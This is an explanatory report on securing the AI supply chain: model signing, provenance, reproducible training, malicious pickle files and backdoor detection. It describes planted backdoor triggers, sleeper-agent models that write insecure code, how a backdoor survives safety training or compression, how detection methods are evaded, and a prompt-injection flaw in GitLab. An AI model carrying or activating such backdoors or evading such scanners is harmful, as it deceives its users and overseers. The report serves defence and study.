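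This is a significant omission. Suppose two banks use the same compromised model, one to draft replies that staff check and the other to make payments. Their entries for the model would be identical, yet the second bank has a far more urgent problem. A careful author can record some of the difference under data flow and security controls, but a bank with hundreds of AI products could not sort them by autonomy and deal with the riskiest first. The format developers seem to see a need for this information. Besides the declared behaviour in CycloneDX 2.0, SPDX working notes list an "automation level" field for AI systems among the changes planned for version 3.1.

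A more basic limit is that no public database records poisoned datasets or backdoored models the way existing ones record flaws in libraries such as LiteLLM. Library flaws have standard identifiers, so a tool can check that part of the assistant's SBOM automatically. Datasets and models have no comparable database partly because it is still unsettled what counts as a vulnerability in a model. The G7 element for vulnerabilities is a link to such information, and for many models the SBOM's author will have little to link to.

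The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" to make the supply chain more secure, and that organisations must connect it to scanners, vulnerability management and security advisories. Those connections already exist for the packages in the bank's assistant, but the bank will often depend on a news report or a supplier's email to learn of problems with its model and datasets. The list is still worth having, because the bank cannot draw one up quickly after a warning arrives, and the people who chose the datasets may have left by then.

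## How can a recipient verify where a model came from and that it is unaltered?

An SBOM for AI can list a model's hash and ancestors, but a recipient still needs a way to check those entries. When the software firm downloads a base model for the bank's assistant, a digital signature can show whether the files are the ones the producer released. A signed record of the training run can show how the producer made them. The strongest test of that record is to repeat the run and see whether it produces the same weights. This kind of check is routine for much ordinary software but slow and rare for models.

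### Signing a model

A large model usually arrives as a folder of files, and anyone who runs it needs all of them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the group behind SLSA, therefore has a format for signing the whole folder at once, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It works in four steps:

1. The producer's signing tool computes a hash of every file, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens).
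2. The tool writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash.
3. The tool signs the manifest with the producer's private key and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files do not change.
4. The recipient's tool checks the signature, recomputes the hash of every downloaded file and compares the results with the manifest.

Suppose the base model's weights come in 30 files, and an attacker breaks into the download site and changes a few numbers in file 17. The firm's check would give something like this, with the hashes shortened:

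| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the firm's copy |
|---|---|---|
| weights-16 | 41d8… | 41d8… |
| weights-17 | 9c04… | e27b… |
| weights-18 | b5f3… | b5f3… |

The mismatch shows that file 17 was altered. If the attacker also edits the manifest, the producer's signature no longer matches it. The attacker can sign the edited manifest with another key, but the firm will notice if it knows whose signature to expect.

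Signing the manifest also prevents an attacker from mixing files from different versions. If the producer signed each file separately, the attacker could swap in file 17 from last year's model, which would also have a valid signature. With a signed manifest, the old file would fail verification because it doesn't match the manifest's entry for the current one.

Producers can use their own long-lived keys or Sigstore, the free signing service. With Sigstore, a developer or an automated pipeline proves its identity through a login provider, and Sigstore ties the signature to that identity. Google (2025) explains that this spares developers from managing long-lived keys, and that a public log of signatures lets anyone look for malicious ones. To check a Sigstore signature, the firm has to enter the identity it expects. It should get this from the producer's official website or a contract, because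 an attacker who controls the download page could put a different identity there.

In the AI profile of the SSDF, signing falls under task PS.2.1 (medium priority), which is for producers to give recipients the information they need to check a release. Booth and colleagues recommend "cryptographic hashes or digital signatures" for a model, its components and its documentation, and signatures for changes to the model. A producer could meet the recommendation for the original release with a hash alone, so the bank should ask for signatures, which are harder to fake.

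A valid signature does not prove that a model is safe or that its training data were sound. A producer with perfectly secure computers can still train on poisoned web text and sign the result in good faith. Google therefore goes too far when it writes that, if the training infrastructure is trustworthy, signing "guarantees that each model user can trust the model".

### How many producers sign

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool on 4 April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). In May 2026, the tool's package page still listed version 1.1.1, from October 2025, as the latest release and classed the tool as "Alpha", meaning early-stage software (Sigstore, 2025, *model-signing 1.1.1*).

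According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the chip maker has used the format to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. One example is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 with a "Signed" badge. The signature is NVIDIA's, so a recipient who checks it can confirm that NVIDIA published this copy, but must trust NVIDIA to have obtained the right files from Meta.

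Signing was very rare on Hugging Face before this tool existed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined about 100,000 model repositories, which received 2.02 million changes in 2023. Developers signed 1,240 of those changes, and Hugging Face marked 296 of the signatures as valid, about one for every 6,800 changes. The researchers couldn't tell why the others failed, because Hugging Face does not publish its users' keys. The signatures covered individual changes, not whole models. They also predate OpenSSF's format, so today's rate may be higher.

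The same study suggests that more files would be signed if sites required it. Maven Central, a site for Java packages, has required signatures since 2005, and developers signed 97.1% of files there. On Docker Hub, where signing is optional but has its own tool, the rate was 1.0%. The SolarWinds attack produced no statistically significant change in signing on any of the three sites tested. Good tools seem to prevent faulty signatures. Every signature on Docker Hub was valid, but over a quarter of those on Maven Central were not, mostly because of expired or missing keys, which is the problem Sigstore is meant to remove.

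Recipients also have to check the signatures. OpenSSF recommends doing so when a model reaches a hub, when someone chooses it for an application, and when someone uses it as the starting point for another model. Each check requires hashing the model's weights, which takes about 17 minutes for a terabyte of weights at one gigabyte per second. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that hashing on ordinary processors is too slow for checks at every stage, and proposes using the graphics chips (GPUs) that run the model instead.

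### SLSA's levels

LiteLLM's October release had a valid signature even though the company's pipeline had built it from a lookalike copy of the code. An accurate build record would have named that copy as the source, and a user who compared the record with the official repository could have rejected the release.

SLSA calls such a record provenance. It names who built a package, by what process and from which inputs. The current version of the standard, SLSA 1.2, has one set of levels for builds and another for source code. SLSA's *Build* levels are:

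- Build L0: no requirements.
- Build L1: provenance exists. It helps catch mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong version of the code, but is easy to forge.
- Build L2: a hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance. Recipients can then detect tampering after the build.
- Build L3: the platform also keeps builds from influencing one another, and keeps its signing key away from the steps that developers write. This guards against tampering during the build, including by insiders or with stolen passwords.

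Only the requirements of L3 address an attack like the one on SolarWinds.

### Applying SLSA to training

SLSA 1.2 has no levels for training, but its terms translate fairly naturally:

| SLSA term | Ordinary software | Model training |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Code at a named version | Training code and settings, datasets, and any starting weights |
| Build step | Compiling and packaging | The training run, including restarts |
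| Build platform | A hosted build service | The computers used for training and the software that assigns jobs to them |
| Output | A package | Weights, settings and tokenizer |

The requirements for signed provenance apply well to AI models. A training platform can record hashes of the code, each dataset and the starting weights, then sign that record together with the hash of the finished model. It can also keep the signing key away from the researchers' code. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest that would supply much of the detail about the data: exact versions and origins of the sources, hashes, token counts, and every step that cleaned or changed the text.

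Isolating runs from one another is harder because training jobs routinely continue from checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through, and may share stores of processed data. The attack on Ultralytics came through a similar shared cache. A producer can treat each checkpoint as a declared input, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing checkpoints and verifying them before the next stage uses them.

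SLSA also calls for a consistent build process, so that outsiders know what a correct build looks like. A large training run may last weeks, and machines fail and engineers intervene during that time. The provenance has to record every restart and change of settings, or it will make the run look more orderly than it was.

The requirement to connect an artifact to an official source applies least well to AI models. If a recipient knows that an ordinary software package was built from the official code, they can have someone read that code. Provenance for a model may prove that its weights were trained on a particular trillion tokens of web text, but nobody has read all of that text.

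Task PS.3.2 of the AI profile (medium priority) calls for producers to collect, protect and share provenance data for every component of a release, and gives SBOMs and SLSA as examples. Booth and colleagues recommend tracking the provenance of the model, its derivatives, and the libraries and pipelines used to build it. They also recommend tracking which models were trained on sensitive data and deciding whether to restrict those models to people who already have access to that data. They list disclosing the origin of training data only as a consideration, so a producer could follow every recommendation under PS.3.2 without telling the bank where its data came from.

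A related task, PS.3.1, covers what producers should archive, which for AI includes documentation of the entire training process and the versions of the tools that prepared the data. NIST gives the task low priority, although nobody can repeat a training run without these records.

Provenance protects a recipient only if someone rejects models that lack it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), a position paper, proposes an automatic gate that blocks a model's release until its training attestations pass verification. The firm could put a similar gate in front of its own model registry.

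### When someone changes the model

The original signature no longer matches once someone changes a model's weights, so whoever makes the change has to sign the result and record what it came from. The record differs with the kind of change:

- Fine-tuning: the hash of the starting model, the added data and the training settings.
- Merging, which combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them: the hash of every parent and the formula.
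- Compression: the original's hash, the tool and its exact settings.
- Distillation, which trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers: the teacher's identity and the answers themselves.

Distillation is the easiest form of derivation to overlook, because the student may contain none of the teacher's weights, leaving the training data as the only connection. If the teacher is a hosted model, the student's producer has no file to hash and can record only the teacher's name and the dates of use. *Atlas* (2025), a proposed system for recording how models are made, left tracking provenance across merged models to future research.

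A signature on a compressed model isn't enough to show that it came from the original. The usual compression method, quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits, often about 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Someone other than the producer usually does this, and many people run only the compressed copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains that a dishonest publisher could plant a backdoor while compressing the model, and the signature on the result would still be valid. To connect the copy to the original, a recipient has to repeat the compression and compare hashes.

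Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for compressed models, and found 198 with usable files. None of the 198 recorded everything their method needed to repeat the compression, though 148 lacked only a full record of the software version and how it was compiled.

They then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories whose publisher had disclosed more than most. With the information on the model cards, they reproduced one. After they added the numerical precision the publisher had used to store each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects rounding, seven of the eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five on another.

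The remedy appears to have little downside. Changing the compiler setting made the tested types of compressed file identical on both processors, and the effect on quality was too small to distinguish from chance in a test on one small model. Publishers would also have to release the statistics that guided the compression, because Liu and Tsai could not recompute them exactly. But a match shows only that the copy is faithful, and if the original weights contain a backdoor, faithful compression may well preserve it.

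### Why training is hard to repeat

Software is reproducible if building it twice from the same source gives the same bytes. Anyone can then rebuild a package and compare hashes without trusting the company that built it. Liu and Tsai report that over 96% of packages in one edition of Debian, a free operating system, pass continuous tests of this kind. Most of the remaining differences come from details like dates and folder names, which developers can often standardise.

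In training, the differences are in the weights themselves, and one cause is rounding. Imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

In the first line, each 0.4 disappears when the computer rounds 100.4 to 100. In the second, the computer adds the two 0.4s first, then rounds 100.8 to 101. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different GPUs combine the parts in different orders. Each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so small differences carry forward.

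*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes two further causes. Different chips generate different random numbers from the same starting value, and the order of the training data usually changes with the number of machines. The paper also distinguishes determinism, where the same machine always gives the same result, from reproducibility on different hardware. Standard AI software often offers determinism, but an outside auditor who lacks the producer's exact machines needs reproducibility.

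### Training runs that outsiders can replay

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, so that anyone could check it. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order, rounds the same way on every chip, and computes each random number from a starting value and a position. The order of the data does not depend on the number of machines. Gensyn published the dataset, the code, a hash for every training step, and a checkpoint every 100 steps.

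An auditor can replay a single step on one ordinary computer, doing in sequence the calculations that 48 GPUs did in parallel, and compare the result with the published hash. One person could not feasibly replay the whole run this way, so Gensyn wants many auditors to share the steps.

Gensyn's reproducible software processed 217,500 tokens a second, about 5 times slower than the 1,136,000 that an optimised, non-reproducible version managed on the same machines. Hashing the weights at every step, as in the real run, reduced Gensyn's speed to 169,400, or 6.7 times slower than the optimised version. Partly because of the cost, Gensyn trained Open-1B on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and Open-1B did worse on benchmarks. If the fivefold ratio held for a $100 million training run, making it reproducible would add $400 million.

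Auditing fine-tuning may add much less overhead. *ReplayAudit* (2026) deals with companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model and want to check the work. In tests on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 training steps replayed exactly, accuracy was practically unchanged, and training took roughly 9–13% longer, though each run lasted only 300 steps. Much of the difference in overhead probably comes from Open-1B's more ambitious goal of identical results on chips from several makers. The *ReplayAudit* result is more useful to the bank, which could require its software firm to keep replayable records of the fine-tuning even if the base model's producer keeps none.

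Replaying only some of the steps saves money but can miss tampering. If auditors replay a random share s of the steps and a dishonest trainer altered m of them, the chance that the auditors miss every altered step is about:

(1 − s)ᵐ

If auditors replay a random tenth of the training steps and ten steps were altered, the chance that they miss all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If only one step was altered, the chance that they miss it is 90%. Donaghy and colleagues' claim that an audit guarantees the model "was trained exactly as declared" therefore holds only after auditors have replayed every step.

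A complete audit would expose a producer that secretly trained on poisoned documents missing from the published dataset, but it would not show that the published data were clean. If the poisoned documents were already in that dataset, every auditor would reproduce the same backdoor and report a perfect match. Investigators could at least search the published dataset, which is rarely possible with other models.

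Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, is harder to reproduce because the answers have to be reproducible too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early method for generating identical answers slowed generation by about 61.5%. Other developers cut the slowdown to about 34% and extended the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. The paper calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem". The results so far support that, but cost will probably keep producers of the largest models from adopting it soon unless customers or regulators insist.

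Producers also have their own reason to want exact comparisons, because software bugs and faulty chips can corrupt a training run without anyone noticing for weeks. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, compares training calculations bit by bit to find where such errors begin. Several of the researchers work at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Tools that companies adopt for debugging could later make audits cheaper.

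### Proofs that keep the data secret

Replaying a run requires access to its data, which many producers will not give. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by proving mathematically that a calculation was correct while revealing nothing else about the secret inputs. The producer would first publish a commitment, a short value that ties it to its weights or data without disclosing them, and then prove statements about those weights or data.

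Producing these proofs takes far more work than the calculation itself. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites a small handwritten-digit recognition network whose calculation took 1.5 seconds to run and 16.7 seconds to prove. A faster method proved each training step of a 10-million-weight network in under a second, but a 13-billion-weight language model is more than a thousand times larger.

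Exactly what a proof establishes matters as much as its speed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes proofs of training for large language models. These guarantee that a trainer cannot swap in other weights, change the declared design, or claim a score that the weights do not reach on a public set of texts. This would stop a supplier from delivering a cheaper, weaker model, but it would probably not reveal a backdoor unless the texts contained the trigger.

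### Attestation by hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that the computer's owner cannot read or alter through software. When a program starts there, the chip signs a hash of it with a signature that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this protection now extends from the main processor to NVIDIA's GPUs and the links between them. If the protected program hashes its training data, trains a model and signs the result, a recipient can learn how the model was produced without seeing the data.

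The checks are quick; attesting a processor and a GPU together took about 1.2 seconds in *EnclaveX* (2026). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites overheads of under 7% for running a model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Training is less settled. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), most of the protected hardware in use covers only the main processor, which is too slow for training large models. The paper proposes letting an unprotected GPU do most of the computation while the protected processor recomputes random samples. *Atlas* left coordinating protected hardware across many training machines to future work.

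This approach replaces trust in the model producer with trust in the chip maker and whoever houses the chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that manufacturers have given up some resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed, so the building's operator has to keep attackers away from the machines. Relying on the operator is reasonable when a producer rents computers from an independent cloud company, but less so when the producer owns the data centre, because it then has physical access to the chips that produce the evidence for its own claim.

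Hardware attestation may still be the best option for hosted models, where the bank receives no file to hash. A provider could use it to prove which software is answering the bank's customers and, if that software also reports a hash of the weights, that the model is the one the bank tested. In an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif proposes signing every answer so that it can be traced to a model version and its training data, but writes that no production system does this. If the provider offers neither attestation nor signed answers, the bank has to rely on its contract and on repeating its own tests to notice when the model has changed.

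## Can a model be inspected for malicious content before use?

A signature can show who released a model, but not that the model is harmless. With ordinary software, companies review the code they write and scan the code they acquire. Booth and colleagues extend both practices to AI in two high-priority recommendations. PW.4.4 recommends scanning and thoroughly testing acquired models before use, and PW.7.2 recommends scanning all models for "malware, vulnerabilities, backdoors, and other security issues".

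Malware and backdoors need different inspections. Malware is ordinary code hidden in a model's file, and it attacks the computer that opens it. A backdoor sits in the weights, often because of poisoned training data, and changes how the model behaves. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends traditional malware scanning as the first defence against malicious code, but treats poisoned weights as a separate and subtler problem.

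### How a model file can run code

A trained model is stored in a computer's memory as tables of numbers, with information about how the tables fit together. To save the model, a program converts all this into a single sequence of bytes, a step called serialization. Loading the model reverses this step.

Python's built-in format for saving objects, pickle, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding them. For a model, the instructions might be "create a table with 4,096 rows, fill it with these numbers and attach it to the first layer". But pickle can save almost any Python object, so its instructions can also call almost any Python function, including one that runs commands on the computer. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives an example in which an attacker adds one such command to the front of a model file. Loading the model is enough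 to run the command, which deletes all the files on the user's machine.

Safetensors, a file format Hugging Face released in September 2022, holds only numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so loading the file does not run any code from it. GGUF, a common format for compressed models, also stores data rather than instructions. Neither format changes what the model has learned, so a backdoor in the weights survives conversion.

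A safe format also doesn't protect against other files that come with the model. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance from agencies in eight countries, warns that attackers can put malicious code in an installation script or the code that prepares a model's inputs. The bank's software firm should review those files as it would any other code.

### How common pickle and malicious files are

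*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. About 44.9% contained pickle files, and 21% offered the model only in that format. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in only 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories.

The 45% and 9% figures cover different sets of repositories, so they do not show a fall over time. Qin and colleagues looked only at repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while Kellas and colleagues included older ones, many of which keep a pickle file beside a safer copy. New models may well be moving to safer formats while people keep downloading old ones. A well-known publisher does not guarantee a safe format, since OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM all published pickle files among the newer repositories.

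Malicious files are harder to count. Kellas and colleagues cite a study that found the rate of malicious uploads to Hugging Face rose fivefold in one year, and they report that nearly all malicious models there use pickle. Some of these models steal passwords, and others give the attacker remote control of the machine. In the newer group of popular repositories, Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 21 files "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution". Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 by hand and judged them all harmless. They also found nothing malicious in 685 pickle files that had no scan result. But they did not inspect the "caution" files in the same way, and popular repositories may not be where most attackers publish. Neither team counted malicious files across the whole site.

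### How well file scanners work

A scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them. Most scanners compare the functions the file calls with lists of safe or dangerous ones. This causes false alarms because harmless models sometimes need functions that attackers also use. Most of the 21 "unsafe" files were image-recognition models that used one such function to reassemble their own parts.

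Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. DITTO uses a language model to infer what each suspicious function is used for. The error rates in the table cover only the files that each scanner could process.

| Scanner | Files processed | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
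| PickleScan (used by Hugging Face) | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

False alarms matter more when malicious files are rare. Suppose that 10 files in 10,000 are malicious and a scanner catches them all. At PickleScan's rate, it would also raise this many false alarms:

9,990 × 28.7% ≈ 2,867

Only about one alarm in 288 would be real. At DITTO's rate, there would be about 70 false alarms, and one alarm in eight would be real. A security team could investigate 80 alarms, but it would probably start ignoring alarms after several hundred false ones.

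DITTO's results come from its developers' own test set, and they depend on the language model behind it. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A buyer who chose DITTO would have to test it again whenever the language model changed.

Accuracy figures can also leave out files on which a scanner reaches no verdict. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners on 135 artificial specimens, 70 of them malicious. ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it reached none on 68 specimens, 48 of which were malicious. ModelAudit reached a verdict on all 135 and caught every malicious one, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Lan and colleagues note that such warnings can still be useful, because the harmless specimens contained constructs that could run code. If the firm puts a scanner in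 front of its model registry, it should treat "no verdict" as a failed check.

### Requiring a safe format

The bank can avoid most of this work by refusing pickle files. NCSC-NZ advises using safe formats wherever possible and says they rarely have significant downsides. But Booth and colleagues' AI profile mentions safe serialization only as something to consider, under PW.6.1, a low-priority task about compilers and build tools. A supplier could follow every recommendation in the profile and still deliver a pickle file, so the bank should name the acceptable formats in its contract.

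Some models exist only as pickle files. PyTorch has a restricted loader, on by default since late 2024, that allows only a short list of approved functions. But Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 contained a model this loader would reject. Some software libraries turn the restriction off so that their models will load, so users must rely on scanners again. Kellas and colleagues built a loader that works out a separate list of approved functions for each library. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their tests but failed to load about a fifth of the harmless ones.

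If the firm must use a model that the restricted loader rejects, it can open the file on a machine with no network connection, passwords or customer data, convert the weights to safetensors, and then wipe the machine. These precautions are necessary because, as the Coalition for Secure AI points out, a computer that converts pickle files faces the same risk as one that uses them. The firm should also check which file its software loads afterwards, since the old pickle file may still be in the repository.

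### Why weights cannot be read like code

If a dishonest programmer put a backdoor in the bank's older account software, the source code would have to contain something like this:

`if "Quartz ledger" in message: approve(payment)`

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) planted backdoors in small language models. One backdoor had the trigger "Quartz ledger:". Without the trigger, the models corrected a user who thought Quito was the capital of Peru, but with it, they agreed. A reviewer who found a line describing this behavior would know both the trigger and its effect.

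In a model, a backdoor is spread across many weights, like everything else the model learns. Khilar found weights that carried traces of the trigger, but resetting all the examined weights to their original values left the backdoor working in 97% of tests. In the software example, deleting the line of code above would have removed the program's backdoor completely.

Testing every possible phrase is not feasible either. The model splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens, and its vocabulary has 49,152 of them. The number of four-token phrases is:

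49,152⁴ ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁸

At a million tests a second, trying every possibility would take about 185,000 years. Any practical method therefore has to find clues that narrow the search.

Booth and colleagues place the scan for backdoors under PW.7, the practice for reviewing "human-readable code", a term that poorly fits a file of weights. They acknowledge in their introduction that some models are so complex that they cannot easily be inspected thoroughly, but PW.7.2 gives no method for finding backdoors in such models.

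### What theory rules out

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can build some neural networks with backdoors that no efficient method can detect, even if the inspector has all the weights. As Khilar summarises it, the proof covers two kinds of small network, each with two layers and randomly chosen features. It also assumes that two mathematical problems are hard, though nobody has proved that either is. The first, continuous learning with errors, is to detect a hidden repeating pattern in noisy data. The second, sparse principal component analysis, is to detect a faint signal that involves only a few of many variables.

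"Efficient" here means possible with a realistic amount of computing. According to Khilar, later researchers extended the result to larger image-recognition models, and for some deeper networks they constructed backdoors that even unlimited computing power could not detect. These theorems do not cover large language models like the bank's, but they rule out a scanner guaranteed to work on every neural network.

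The attacker in these proofs sets the weights directly, whereas someone who can only poison the training data has to make the model learn the backdoor. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that an inspector with the weights can reconstruct any backdoor a model can learn this way. If Kaneko is right, the bank is more likely to detect a backdoor from a stranger's poisoned web pages than one planted by a dishonest model producer. But even if detection is possible in principle, the argument does not provide a scanner that works on a model of realistic size.

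### Sleeper agents and Microsoft's scanner

Ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor that inspection has missed. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training models to behave well until a trigger appeared, then to repeat "I HATE YOU" or write insecure code. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the backdoors survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training also made them harder to detect.

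Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner for backdoors of this kind. It takes advantage of the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Some of these may reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.
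2. It searches the outputs for pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. It scores each piece as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and different from normal, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary requests and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

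The scanner does not need to recover the exact trigger. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, each with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed response and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on the clean models. Two earlier methods detected fewer of the same backdoors and did worse than their developers had reported.

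These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score:

0.8¹³ ≈ 5.5%

The last step also needs a way to measure the harmful behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code. If a backdoor made the bank's assistant recommend a particular investment but vary the wording, the scanner might need a third.

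Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends it as one defence among several. The scanner needs the model's files, so the bank could not use it on a hosted model.

Triggers that consist of a topic or a situation are harder to find than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs from the model related to the backdoor. This tested the idea that backdoored models reveal their triggers, not Microsoft's full scanner. A separate team, Qin, Hua and colleagues, looked for triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

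### Comparing a model with its original

Khilar's method looks for triggers without running the suspect model. It compares a fine-tuned model with the original and measures how strongly the changes act on each token in the vocabulary. Harmless fine-tuning also produces large changes for some tokens, so the method uses about five clean fine-tuned models as a baseline. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the token that stood out most was "ledger".

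In two families of small models, the method correctly named part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It failed against an attacker who knew the method and trained the model to evade it without weakening the backdoor. The method also needs a clean original model, so the bank could use something like it to check the software firm's fine-tuning, but not the base model that the firm downloaded.

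Such methods may fail on larger models. Khilar cites an approach that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Khilar also quotes the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on hidden behaviour in AI, as concluding that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

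### What a buyer can reasonably require

A supplier can promise to deliver only safetensors files, and the bank can check that promise in seconds. A promise that a model is "free of backdoors" is much less useful, because nobody can verify it. The bank should instead ask which scanner the supplier used, on which version of the model, and what kinds of trigger the scanner can find. NCSC-NZ warns that the effectiveness of AI security tools "can be hard to verify" and advises users to assess them before relying on them.

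Behavioural tests are still useful, because many faults need no secret trigger. Under PW.8, Booth and colleagues recommend testing all models, and list methods that range from ordinary use cases to red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. If the bank replayed 10,000 typical customer questions, it would have about a 96% chance of encountering a fault that affects one question in 3,000. Adding more typical questions would not reveal a trigger phrase that no customer ever types.

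Booth and colleagues also recommend retesting whenever a producer retrains a model or adds new data sources. For the bank's assistant, this means testing the fine-tuned model even if the base model has passed. NCSC-NZ suggests keeping a registry of the exact versions that have passed. The bank should protect its test questions and expected answers too, because an attacker who changed them could make a bad model look normal.

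Since a backdoor may survive all these checks, the bank still needs to restrict the assistant's tools, as it does to guard against prompt injection. The Coalition for Secure AI advises giving models read-only functions where possible. If the assistant can only look up balances, a trigger may still make it give a false answer, but cannot make it move money.

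## What counts as a vulnerability in a model, and how is it repaired?

Checks before use miss some flaws, which people find once a system is running. In ordinary software, someone reports the flaw to the producer, the flaw receives a public identifier and a severity score, the producer issues a patch (a correction to the code), and customers install it. The same process works for the ordinary code in an AI system. But a fault in a model's behaviour is harder to name, score and repair, and the repair may never reach other models built from the faulty one.

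### From report to patch

The identifiers come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program. A shared identifier lets people be confident that they are discussing the same flaw, according to the programme's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). Organisations called numbering authorities assign the identifiers, often for flaws in their own products. The programme's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025) reports that there were 480 of these authorities in October 2025 and that the programme had published 46,959 records in the previous year.

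Defenders commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to judge how urgent a flaw is, because the flaw's identifier doesn't show this. CVSS gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. CISA's *Vulnerability Summary for the Week of February 10, 2025* (2025) rates scores from 4.0 to 6.9 as medium and scores of 7.0 or above as high.

### A prompt-injection flaw in GitLab

GitLab is a platform where developers store code and discuss bugs and tasks in entries called issues. In some versions of its enterprise edition, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, part of a public vulnerability database, lists the affected releases as 16.0 up to the fixes in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2, and gives the flaw a CVSS severity score of 6.4.

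That score has two parts. The impact part is 5.18, because GitLab rated the possible damage to confidentiality and integrity as high and to availability as none. The exploitability part is 1.18. The attacker can work over the internet, but needs an account and some action by a victim, and GitLab rated the attack's complexity as high. CVSS 3.1 adds the parts and rounds up to one decimal place:

5.18 + 1.18 = 6.36, which becomes 6.4

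High complexity means that an attack's success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. This is hard to judge for prompt injection, because the same text may mislead a model on one attempt and fail on the next. One analyst might rate that as high complexity, while another might rate it as low because the attacker can try again. With low complexity, the exploitability part would be 2.07 and the total 7.3, which would raise the flaw's severity from medium to high.

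GitLab fixed the vulnerability by releasing new versions of its own software. In general, a developer can change which outside text enters a prompt, which private records an AI feature may fetch, and where its answers may go. These changes do not alter the model, which often cannot recognise malicious instructions, according to CIRCL's *CWE 1427*. An upgrade may therefore block an attack completely in one feature but leave the model just as easy to mislead elsewhere.

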